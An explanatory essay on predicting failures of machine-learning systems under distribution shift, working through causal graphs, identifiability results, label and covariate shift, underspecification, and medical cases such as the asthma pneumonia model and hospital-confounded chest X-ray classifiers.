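# Can a learned system's failures be predicted without a causal model of its task?

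## What does it mean to predict a failure, and what is a causal model of a task?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its builders collect inputs with their correct answers, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. Most such systems today are neural networks with millions or billions of these numbers. Because nobody picks the numbers by hand, builders judge the system largely by testing it. A system can score well on its tests and still fail in use, sometimes in a way nobody thought to check. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could predict such failures without a causal model of the task, which is an explicit account of which variables produce which others in the process that generates the inputs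 and correct answers.

### Rates, items and modes

Suppose a harbour office has a program that issues storm warnings based on each morning's barometer reading. It learned from ten years of the office's records and is right on 88% of days. One clerk predicts that the program will be wrong on about one morning in eight next year. This is a prediction of its failure rate, the share of cases from a stated population on which a system goes wrong. A second clerk predicts that tomorrow's warning will be false, which is a claim about a single case. A third predicts that the program will issue false warnings day after day if somebody knocks the barometer and leaves the needle pointing low. She has identified a failure mode, a describable class of inputs or conditions on which a system goes wrong in a characteristic way.

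The dispute over causal models is mainly about the third clerk's kind of prediction. Few people doubt that counting errors on a fair sample gives a decent estimate of the failure rate, as long as next year's mornings resemble the sampled ones. But the rate can leave out most of what a user wants to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field for forecasting AI systems' successes and failures, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy the weather is. Success depends on both for C and D, and shows no simple pattern in either for E and F. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell whether A or B is the better choice for a straight road in fog.

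The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the average error in forecasting its outcomes, using the best predictor from a family with a limited budget of data, computing power or input features. Unpredictability therefore depends on the predictors considered. For example, A is easy to predict for someone who has recorded how winding each road is and hard for someone who has not. Unpredictability does not measure quality, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. When outcomes are random, even the best possible forecast has some error. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 70% chance of heads, and its expected Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) is still 0.21.

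Predictions for single items can be added up to give a failure rate, but the rate doesn't show which items will fail. Failure modes are less closely tied to either kind of prediction. The third clerk can be right about the knocked needle without any idea how often people knock barometers. And a good predictor of single items might flag bad mornings without naming a failure mode, because it might rely on a combination of features that nobody can put into words.

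An engineer could also name a failure mode from experience without knowing its cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, an old engineering exercise, and lists how an AI system can fail separately from what causes each failure, how an operator would notice it and which controls would limit it.

The boundaries between failure modes are partly a choice. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) let the tester count a failure as new if it falls outside the categories seen so far in a fixed list, if the fixes already in place would not have stopped it, or if it is not similar enough to earlier failures by some numerical measure. They then put an upper limit on the chance that the next case will fail in a new way. This is a useful intermediate kind of prediction,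 because it concerns failure modes without naming any. It holds only for a fixed population of cases in use, so if nobody knocked the needle during the test period and people start doing so afterwards, the limit no longer applies.

### When a prediction counts

A claim about failure should count as a prediction only if the forecaster makes it before seeing the failure and it is specific enough to be wrong. It should also beat the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the usual outcome.

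The most common mistake in judging predictions is to overlook the base rate, and the classic case comes from weather forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for eighteen districts in the spring of 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

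Finley's forecasts were still better than chance. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and 51 tornadoes occurred in all. Gilbert calculated that 100 random tornado forecasts would be right about 1.8 times (100 × 51 / 2,803). He subtracted this number from Finley's 28 hits and from the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. Dividing the first result by the second (26.2 / 121.2) gives a score of 0.216, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can mislead in the same way when someone forecasts the failures of a good AI system. If the system succeeds on 98% of items, always predicting success is right 98% of the time but finds no failures.

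Researchers who predict success item by item often report AUC-ROC, which avoids this problem. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If we treat tornadoes as the successes and count ties as half, Finley's forecasts score about 0.76, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores exactly 0.5. AUC-ROC measures only the ranking. A predictor that gave a 99% chance of success to every item the system got right and a 98% chance to every item it got wrong would score 1, but its probabilities would be useless to someone deciding whether to trust the system.

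Specificity matters because a vague claim is compatible with any outcome. Karl Popper complained that people could stretch some theories of his day after the fact to explain any conceivable event, and he wanted theories to make risky predictions instead. "If the needle sticks at low, more than half the warnings will be false" is a risky prediction because it could be proved wrong, unlike "The system may behave unexpectedly on unusual inputs."

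Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a claim is made before the result is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were fit to impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that its support comes from those grounds rather than from the timing, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made early.

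Patrick Maher's thought experiment suggests, however, that it matters whether a prediction is made before the result is known. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the hundredth toss, but nearly everyone would rather bet with the second person, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

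Keynes's and Maher's views probably lead to the same practice when applied to failures of learned systems. The goal is to know whether a method of predicting failures will work on the next system, and a single hit is weak evidence of that. A record of hits and misses is much better, but it exists only if forecasters write down their claims in advance. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* recommends that scientists in general do this to counter hindsight bias and forgetting. An explanation found afterwards can still be true and help repair the system, but it is little evidence of whether the person who found it could have spotted the problem in time.

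### What a held-out test covers

Builders usually set aside some of their examples before training and test the finished system on them. This held-out test shows whether the system has learned something general or has only memorised its training examples. The test is "in-distribution" because the training and test examples come from the same source. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress the importance of this condition. In theory, suitable learning methods are guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error rate if they have enough examples drawn independently from one unchanging source. If conditions change, the guarantee no longer holds and the predictions can become arbitrarily bad.

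A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on, and cases from a different source are called "out-of-distribution". An example from Schölkopf and colleagues illustrates two simple forms of shift. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low weather stations, but altitude affects average temperature in much the same way in both countries.

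Suppose a system learns to estimate temperature from altitude in Austria and is then used in Switzerland. Some altitudes are more common in one country than the other, but the chance of each temperature at a given altitude is the same. This is called covariate shift. The rule learned in Austria still holds, and the main risk is error at altitudes for which the system saw few examples. If the system instead estimates altitude from temperature, the frequency of the answers changes, while the chance of each temperature at a given altitude stays the same. This is called label shift, and it makes the old rule wrong because a station with a given temperature is more likely to be high up in the country where high stations are more common. Anyone who knew how common each altitude was in Switzerland could correct the rule. Many real shifts are neither covariate shift nor label shift.

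### A graph with three variables

The harbour barometer is one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the instrument, in an example due to Richard Jeffrey, to show how two things can go together though neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer and also brings on a storm. As a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, this is

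needle ← pressure → storm

Behind each arrow stands a mechanism, a rule that fixes a variable from its direct causes plus some chance. To get the probability of a whole day, one multiplies the parts:

P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days. The instrument is imperfect, so the needle points low on 95% of those days and on 5% of the others. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest, or 20% of all days. A program that warns whenever the needle points low is then right 88% of the time, as in the harbour office, and a held-out test on the office's records would confirm this.

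An intervention sets a variable from outside. To represent one in the graph, we delete the arrows that lead into that variable, fix its value and leave every other mechanism alone. If somebody knocks the needle to low, P(needle | pressure) drops out of the product, while P(pressure) and P(storm | pressure) stay the same. Nobody can set the pressure of the atmosphere, but the graph still shows that doing so would affect both the needle and the chance of a storm.

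| | Needle seen at low | Needle set to low | Pressure set to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the needle is low | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Chance that pressure is low | 83% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of a storm | 67% | 20% | 80% |

When the barometer reads low on its own, the chance of a storm is 67%, up from 20% overall, but setting the needle to low doesn't change the weather. The program receives the same input either way, so if the needle is set to low every morning, it warns of a storm every morning and its accuracy falls from 88% to 20%. The third clerk could have derived this failure from the graph before anyone touched the barometer.

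She could not have derived it from ten years of records alone. A rival graph, needle → pressure → storm, in which the needle drives the weather, fits those records equally well. Both graphs imply that the needle carries no further information about storms once the pressure is known, and neither implies any other independence. But in the rival graph, knocking the needle would raise the chance of a storm to 67%, and the warnings would be no less reliable than before. We know which graph is right because we know how barometers work, not because of the readings. The argument that predicting failure requires causal knowledge starts from cases like this, where the same records fit graphs that disagree about the effect of an intervention.

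*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) uses another three-variable graph to illustrate how a system's failures depend on which variables it relies on. A model that estimates a variable partly from one of its effects goes wrong when an intervention sets that effect, while a model that uses only the variable's causes is unaffected.

All of this assumes that one can change a mechanism without disturbing the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues state this assumption as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It is easy to accept for a brass needle, but one would want to check it case by case for a market in which people react to the forecasts.

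### Task, network and training

The third clerk also used a fact that was not in the graph, which is that the program relies on the barometer's needle. Suppose the office had also given the program a camera pointed at the sky. The causal model of the task would gain a variable for cloud, but it still wouldn't show whether the trained program relies on the needle or the clouds. Two programs could both score 88% on the same test, yet a knocked barometer would ruin the predictions of only the one that relies on the needle.

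"Having a causal model" can refer to three different things. A causal model of the task describes which variables produce the inputs and the correct answers, and what would happen to them if something in the world changed. A causal model of the system, here the trained network, describes the internal steps that turn an input into an output, and which of those steps would have to change for the output to change. A causal model of the training process explains why this data and this procedure produced a network that follows the needle rather than the clouds, and what they would have produced if, say, the camera had been cleaner in the early years. Someone can understand any one of these without understanding the others. Meteorologists understand storms without knowing anything about a particular network, and an engineer might trace every step inside the network without knowing that barometers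 stick.

One can also try to predict failures without any of these models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* contrasts its programme with both causal and mechanistic modelling. In its approach, a predictor can estimate the chance of success directly from the features of a case, using only past successes and failures. For the harbour program, such a predictor could learn about knocked needles if the records contained some. If they did not, it might still detect that twenty low readings in a row are unusual and lower its confidence, which would help the office even though nobody had thought of the needle.

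## Why would predicting failure require causal knowledge?

The harbour office's records fit two causal graphs equally well, but the graphs predict different outcomes when somebody knocks the needle. People who think predicting failure requires causal knowledge consider this normal. They believe that collecting more records of inputs and answers never settles every such difference, and that a system trained on the records can fail in ways nobody could have predicted from them.

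### The unused switch

John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* makes the argument informally. In its example, a closed gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements. The winning model is extremely accurate on held-out data, but it contains no information about the inside of the box. The measurements could not have supplied that information, because a box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel in exactly the same way.

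Now suppose that a switch on top of the box disconnects the gears, and that nobody has ever thrown it. When somebody does, the wheel stops and the model keeps predicting that it will turn. A person who had opened the box could have predicted this failure in advance. The argument runs as follows:

1. Records show how inputs and answers went together under the conditions in which somebody collected them.
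2. Several different mechanisms could have produced the same records.
3. These mechanisms agree about the recorded conditions but disagree about some others, such as a thrown switch.
4. Whether a trained system fails under the new conditions depends on which mechanism is the real one.
5. So nobody can tell from the records alone whether the system will fail there.
6. To tell, one has to know the mechanism, which means having a causal model of the task.

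The step from 5 to 6 is the doubtful one. If the records are not enough, something has to be added to them. A causal model would be enough, but it doesn't follow that nothing weaker would be.

Different mechanisms can produce the same records, and this can be shown mathematically. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a causal model of a simple decision problem and constructs a second one that gives the same probabilities to everything an onlooker could observe, but different results when somebody intervenes. A theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, also reported in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), shows more generally that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what would happen under interventions. Some particular questions about interventions may still be answerable from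 such data. For example, the harbour clerk, who knows the right causal graph, can calculate the effect of a knocked needle from the office's records.

Wentworth also imagines someone attaching a motor to the crank, which causes trouble for a different reason. The motor turns the crank faster than any person could, so the model has no examples of those speeds, although the wheel may still follow the crank by the same rule. The switch changes that rule but not the crank's speeds. An alarm for unusual inputs would therefore go off for the motor but not for the switch.

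Wentworth concedes that a model without gears can predict very well if there is plenty of data and nothing changes. He also notes that records can rule out some mechanisms. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's current motion, the box probably contains no heavy flywheel. With background knowledge, people can infer more from the same records. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. In 1979 E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's counts with some guesses about how people cut dice from a block, and concluded that one die was slightly shorter along the axis through the 3 and the 4. Someone with the die and calipers could in principle check this.

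### Inflation and the Phillips curve

Wentworth draws a real-world parallel from economics. A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The major statistical models of the economy came to include this relationship, the Phillips curve, and implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas showed how such a relationship could hold in past data and still disappear once a government tried to exploit it.

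His example is an economy of many separate markets. A supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. A high price might mean that customers want more of the supplier's goods, in which case producing more makes sense, or it might mean that all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. The supplier can't tell which, so it compromises and produces somewhat more whenever its price is higher than the price level it expected. Averaged over all markets, and with prices that drift upward at a steady average rate, this gives

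output − normal output = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

The number k is larger when suppliers can easily shift production between periods. It is smaller when general inflation is erratic, because a high price is then weaker evidence of real demand.

Suppose k is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above normal, and a year of zero inflation lowers it by 1%. As long as expectations stay at 2%, an economist plotting the records will see a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government now aims for 4% every year, suppliers come to expect 4% and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, k falls too, so even surprise inflation has less effect than before. The economist can't see either change in the old records, because they were collected before the policy began.

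Economists had used most of the major statistical models to test whether a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment the same, and every test rejected the idea. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had argued for the idea from the behaviour of individual workers and firms. According to Wentworth, they published models predicting that the statistical models would break down before the 1970s, when several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. This counts as a prediction of failure because they specified how the statistical models would fail and under what condition, even though they gave no date.

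Lucas limited his claim in two ways. He thought his critique only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasting, which the statistical models did well. Forecasters used their recent errors to adjust the equations, and this works without any theory of why the equations drift, provided they drift slowly. He also did not think that knowing the mechanism made everything predictable. If a government changes policy by a series of unannounced decisions with no pattern, people's expectations will follow no pattern either, and he doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the result.

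How much expectations matter also varies from case to case. In Lucas's rough calculation, an investment tax credit that firms expect to be brief has about seven times the effect of one they expect to be permanent, because firms hurry to invest before the brief one ends.

### One hospital, many accuracies

The gearbox and the Phillips curve are single cases, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. In the paper, a forecaster has to work out how accurate a classifier will be in a new setting. The forecaster has the classifier itself and knows exactly how inputs and answers go together in the training setting and how common each input is in the new one, but doesn't have the correct answers for the new setting.

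A small example shows the difficulty. Half the patients in a hospital's training data have a disease. A sign, x, is present in 90% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, and the classifier labels a patient sick whenever x is present. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly labels 450 of the 500 sick and 300 of the 500 healthy, so its accuracy is 75%. The hospital then lends the classifier to a second hospital, where 45% of patients have x, compared with 65% at the first. Nobody has diagnosed the second hospital's patients yet.

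Suppose first that x is a risk factor, something that helps to cause the disease, and that the chance of disease given x is the same in both hospitals. This is called covariate shift. In the training data, 450 of the 650 patients with x were sick (69.2%), and 300 of the 350 without x were healthy (85.7%). Of 1,000 new patients, 450 have x and 550 do not. The classifier will correctly classify about 312 of the patients with x (450 × 0.692) and 471 of those without it (550 × 0.857), for an accuracy of about 78%, slightly better than before.

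Now suppose that x is a symptom, which the disease produces equally often everywhere, and that only the share of sick patients differs (label shift). If n of the 1,000 new patients are sick, then 0.9n + 0.4(1,000 − n) of them have x. Setting this equal to 450 gives n = 100. The classifier will correctly classify 90 of the 100 sick patients and 540 of the 900 healthy ones, so its accuracy will fall to 63%.

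Without any assumptions, the classifier could be right about every patient, if everyone with x is sick and everyone else is healthy, or wrong about every patient, if the reverse is true. The table adds one more possibility, in which x is a symptom and half the patients are sick, as before, but the second hospital's instrument misses about three in ten of the signs that the first hospital's would have caught.

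| Assumption about the second hospital | Share of patients who are sick | Chance of disease with x | Chance of disease without x | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 39% | 69% | 14% | 78% |
| Label shift | 10% | 20% | 2% | 63% |
| Less sensitive instrument | 50% | 69% | 34% | 67% |
| None, best case | 45% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| None, worst case | 55% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All five rows are consistent with everything the forecaster knows. More training data or more undiagnosed patients from the second hospital wouldn't rule any of them out, because both sets of frequencies are already exact in this example.

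Garg and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 1. Let p_t(y|x) be the probability that y is the correct answer for input x in the new setting (t stands for "target"). A quantity is "identifiable" if only one value fits the available information. Without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new setting is identifiable if and only if p_t(y|x) is.

One half of the proof is that anyone who knows how common each input is, and how likely each answer is given that input, can calculate the expected error rate of any classifier. For the other half, suppose that two versions of p_t(y|x) both fit the available information but differ on some inputs that occur. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, on each of those inputs, gives the answer that is less likely under the first version than under the second. That classifier makes more errors if the first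 version is true. In the hospital example, disease is more likely under covariate shift than under label shift, whether or not a patient has x, so the constructed classifier labels every patient healthy. Its error rate is 39% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift, and the forecaster cannot tell which it will be.

Corollary 1 states that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier. Any such method computes its estimate from the available information, which can be identical under covariate shift and label shift. The method must then return the same estimate for both, and if the true accuracies differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

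The phrase "arbitrary classifier" matters because the proof shows only that some classifier has an accuracy the information leaves open. The information may still determine a particular classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with an example in which, they write, covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. This claim is too strong, and comes from a sign error near the end of their derivation. Suppose, in the hospital example, that x were present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Labelling patients with x as sick would then be 80% accurate under either kind of shift, however common x was in the second hospital. The error doesn't affect Proposition 1 or the corollary, but this counterexample shows that a forecaster sometimes doesn't need to know which kind of shift to expect.

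### What could fill the gap

It has been proved that the forecaster needs some assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one, but not that this assumption has to come from a causal model. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a similar limit for hospital records from several sites. It notes that its results concern ordinary probabilities, and that interpreting a stable probability as the same biological mechanism at work in every hospital requires a further, causal claim.

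Causal knowledge can suggest which assumption to make about how the data have changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues note that without assumptions, the clinic can't determine whether the classifier is still accurate or how many patients really have pneumonia. But diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak can change how many people are ill without changing what the illness looks like on an X-ray, so label shift is a reasonable guess. Covariate shift assumes that patients with the same inputs are equally likely to be ill in both months. That would be a bad guess if the only input were a cough, since a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia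 during an epidemic.

Under label shift, Lipton and colleagues can recover the true number of cases without any new diagnoses. Their method uses the original data to measure how often the classifier flags sick patients and how often it flags healthy ones. It then finds the mixture of sick and healthy patients that would produce the flags seen in the clinic. This is the same equation that gave 100 sick patients in the second hospital. The equation has no unique solution if the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often. The method also requires every disease present in the clinic to have occurred in the training data.

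Knowing the direction of causation is still not enough. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary sepsis model that does well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators notice that input values occur with different frequencies at the two sites and reweight the data, as one would for covariate shift, but performance barely improves. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy was to calibrate the instruments.

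Risk factors can mislead in a similar way. Suppose age makes both x and the disease more common, and the second hospital has younger patients. The chance of disease given x can then change even though x and age affect the disease as they did before. Butler and colleagues think that most shifts in healthcare involve several changes at once. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the two hospitals differ as well as what causes what, and the causal knowledge may be easier to get.

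Other kinds of information can also narrow the range of possible accuracies. Suppose a public-health office reports that 10% of the second hospital's patients have the disease, without identifying them. At best, all 100 sick patients out of 1,000 are among the 450 with x, so the classifier raises 350 false alarms and gets 650 patients right. At worst, none of the sick patients have x, so it raises 450 false alarms and misses all 100 cases. Its accuracy is therefore between 45% and 65%. This rules out covariate shift, which would give 78%, and the forecaster didn't need to know whether x is a cause or a symptom. Partial causal knowledge can narrow the range as well.

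Sometimes the data alone provide evidence against an assumption. Under label shift, x must appear in at least 40% of patients, because it would appear in 40% even at a hospital with no sick patients. If the second hospital found x in only 30%, label shift could not be the whole explanation.

The most direct remedy is to diagnose some patients. A random sample of 100 would give the classifier's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The hospital could do this before anyone acts on the classifier's output, although it is arguably measuring failure rather than predicting it. Sampling doesn't work for a hospital that doesn't exist yet or an intervention that nobody is willing to carry out. Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator that needs no new diagnoses, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some kinds of shift.

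*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) defends a stronger conclusion. Its "Statistical Necessity Theorem" states that any learning method with guarantees outside its training distribution must implicitly encode causal structure. The theorem assumes that a causal model generates the data in every setting, and it divides the features into causal ones, whose relationship to the answer never changes, and spurious ones, whose relationship changes in at least one setting. Given this division, it is unsurprising that a predictor using spurious features does badly in some setting.

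The problem is how the proof divides features. It treats any feature with a stable relationship to the answer as causal, but a symptom can reliably indicate a disease in every hospital where doctors use the system without causing the disease. Fokoué also remarks that the causal assumptions serve as the prior knowledge that any learning method needs in order to generalise. This is close to what Garg and colleagues prove, and it leaves open whether other prior knowledge could serve instead.

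A better argument for the strong conclusion starts from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent here is a system that makes decisions, and its regret is how far a decision falls short of the best one available. The paper proves that an agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. An outsider who saw the agent's decisions under all those shifts could reconstruct the model from them.

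The theorem concerns the agent rather than someone predicting its failures, but similar reasoning applies to the forecaster. By Proposition 1, someone who could state the accuracy of every possible classifier after every possible intervention would also know the chance of each answer given each input after every intervention. That is a large part of a causal model of the task, so being able to predict all failures perfectly probably does amount to causal knowledge. Predicting how one classifier will do in one new hospital takes much less knowledge, as the public-health office's number shows.

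### Equal scores, different failures

In many tasks the input determines the answer. A clear photograph of a cat shows a cat in any country, so the probability of "cat" given the photograph is the same in every setting. The assumption behind covariate shift is that such probabilities stay the same when the inputs change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that this holds automatically when the input determines the answer, even where the answer causes the input. Failures in these tasks are often still hard to predict, because the training data may not determine which rule the network learns.

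D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems with equally good held-out scores. The harbour office's training procedure was underspecified once the program had a camera as well as a barometer, because the program could score equally well by following either the needle or the clouds. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar problem in which a bad rule scores better on the training data than a good one. In that case, one would expect every system trained on the data to fail in the same way. Under underspecification, a good rule would have scored just as well as a bad one, and which rule a system learns can depend on chance details of training.

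To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, all starting from the same partly trained network. They then ran "stress tests" on both classifiers using two existing collections. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs degraded in various ways, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

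| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the spread in the ResNets' scores was about 24 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was little or no help in predicting its score on the degraded images.

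These results support the pessimists only in part. Every ResNet did terribly on pixelated images, so anyone who had tested one copy could have predicted the same failure in the other 49. The seed changed the failure rate by a few percentage points. The networks also date from 2020, and the larger one did much better on every stress test, although its copies still differed more on those tests than on ordinary images.

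The seed had a bigger effect in a language task. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the versions' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The failure here was relying on gender stereotypes, which some versions did much more than others, and their ordinary test scores couldn't be used to tell which.

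Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on images from the types of camera in their training data. Their accuracy varied more on images from a new type of camera. Two copies that had assigned similar probabilities to images from the familiar cameras assigned noticeably different probabilities to images from the new one.

A causal model of the task would probably have helped in one of the paper's examples. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. The scores did about equally well on British people in a large database, but a score's performance on that group was only weakly related to its performance on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135). Knowing which variants actually affect eye pressure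 would give some reason to prefer one score over another, because a variant that is usually inherited with the real cause in one population may not be in another.

Even a correct causal model may not be enough to predict the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard set of equations, then fitted the same equations to the early case numbers. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 1.2 and D is 1. The equations give a peak of about 30% of the population infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. A forecaster who understands the mechanism still can't choose between them without outside information, such as a clinical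 study of how long patients remain infectious.

Knowledge of the task would not have helped much in predicting how the 50 ResNets differed from one another. They were all trained on the same photographs, and nothing about how a camera produces an image of a cat explains why one seed led to fewer errors on pixelated images than another. The researchers found the differences by testing the copies on pixelated images and counting the errors.

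## Which failures were missed because nobody asked how the data arose?

Causal reasoning is more promising for medical data than for the ResNets, because people's decisions shape the data and others can find out about those decisions. Doctors decide whom to treat, technicians choose scanners, and clerks choose billing codes. Four well-known medical systems learned patterns that such decisions had left in the data. In each case, a simple causal fact explains the problem, and somebody knew it before training began.

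### Treatment that hides the danger

In the mid-1990s an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. AUC-ROC measures how well a model rates patients who died as riskier than survivors. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight, scored 0.77.

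*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still decided against the neural network. Another of the project's models, which was less accurate, learned if-then rules that people could read. One plainly odd rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

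A held-out test would not have revealed the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 6% die in intensive care. Nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records went to intensive care, so a model trained on the records puts their risk at about 6%. This is correct for those patients and for held-out patients from the same hospitals. But a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to admit will send asthmatic patients home, where 20% of them will die. The low figure depended on the causal graph's arrow from asthma to intensive care, which the hospital has now deleted.

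Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor choosing the care needs to know how each option would affect a patient's risk of death.

Nobody observed this failure, because the project never used the neural network on real patients. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew how to remove the pattern from the neural network too, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would be able to find. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

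### Images that reveal their source

Asthma was a named feature in the records, but a network that reads X-rays works from pixels, and its builders may not know which features it uses. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested them on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The three collections held 158,323 images in all.

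Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling software there also labelled an image as pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC-ROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. When a test mixes the two hospitals' images, a network can do well just by recognising which hospital each image came from.

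A short calculation shows how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. If the test images had the same shares of pneumonia as the full collections, about 91.5% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random and guess that the Mount Sinai image is the one with pneumonia, we are right for about 73% of pairs (0.915 × 0.80). In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and counting these as half right brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital.

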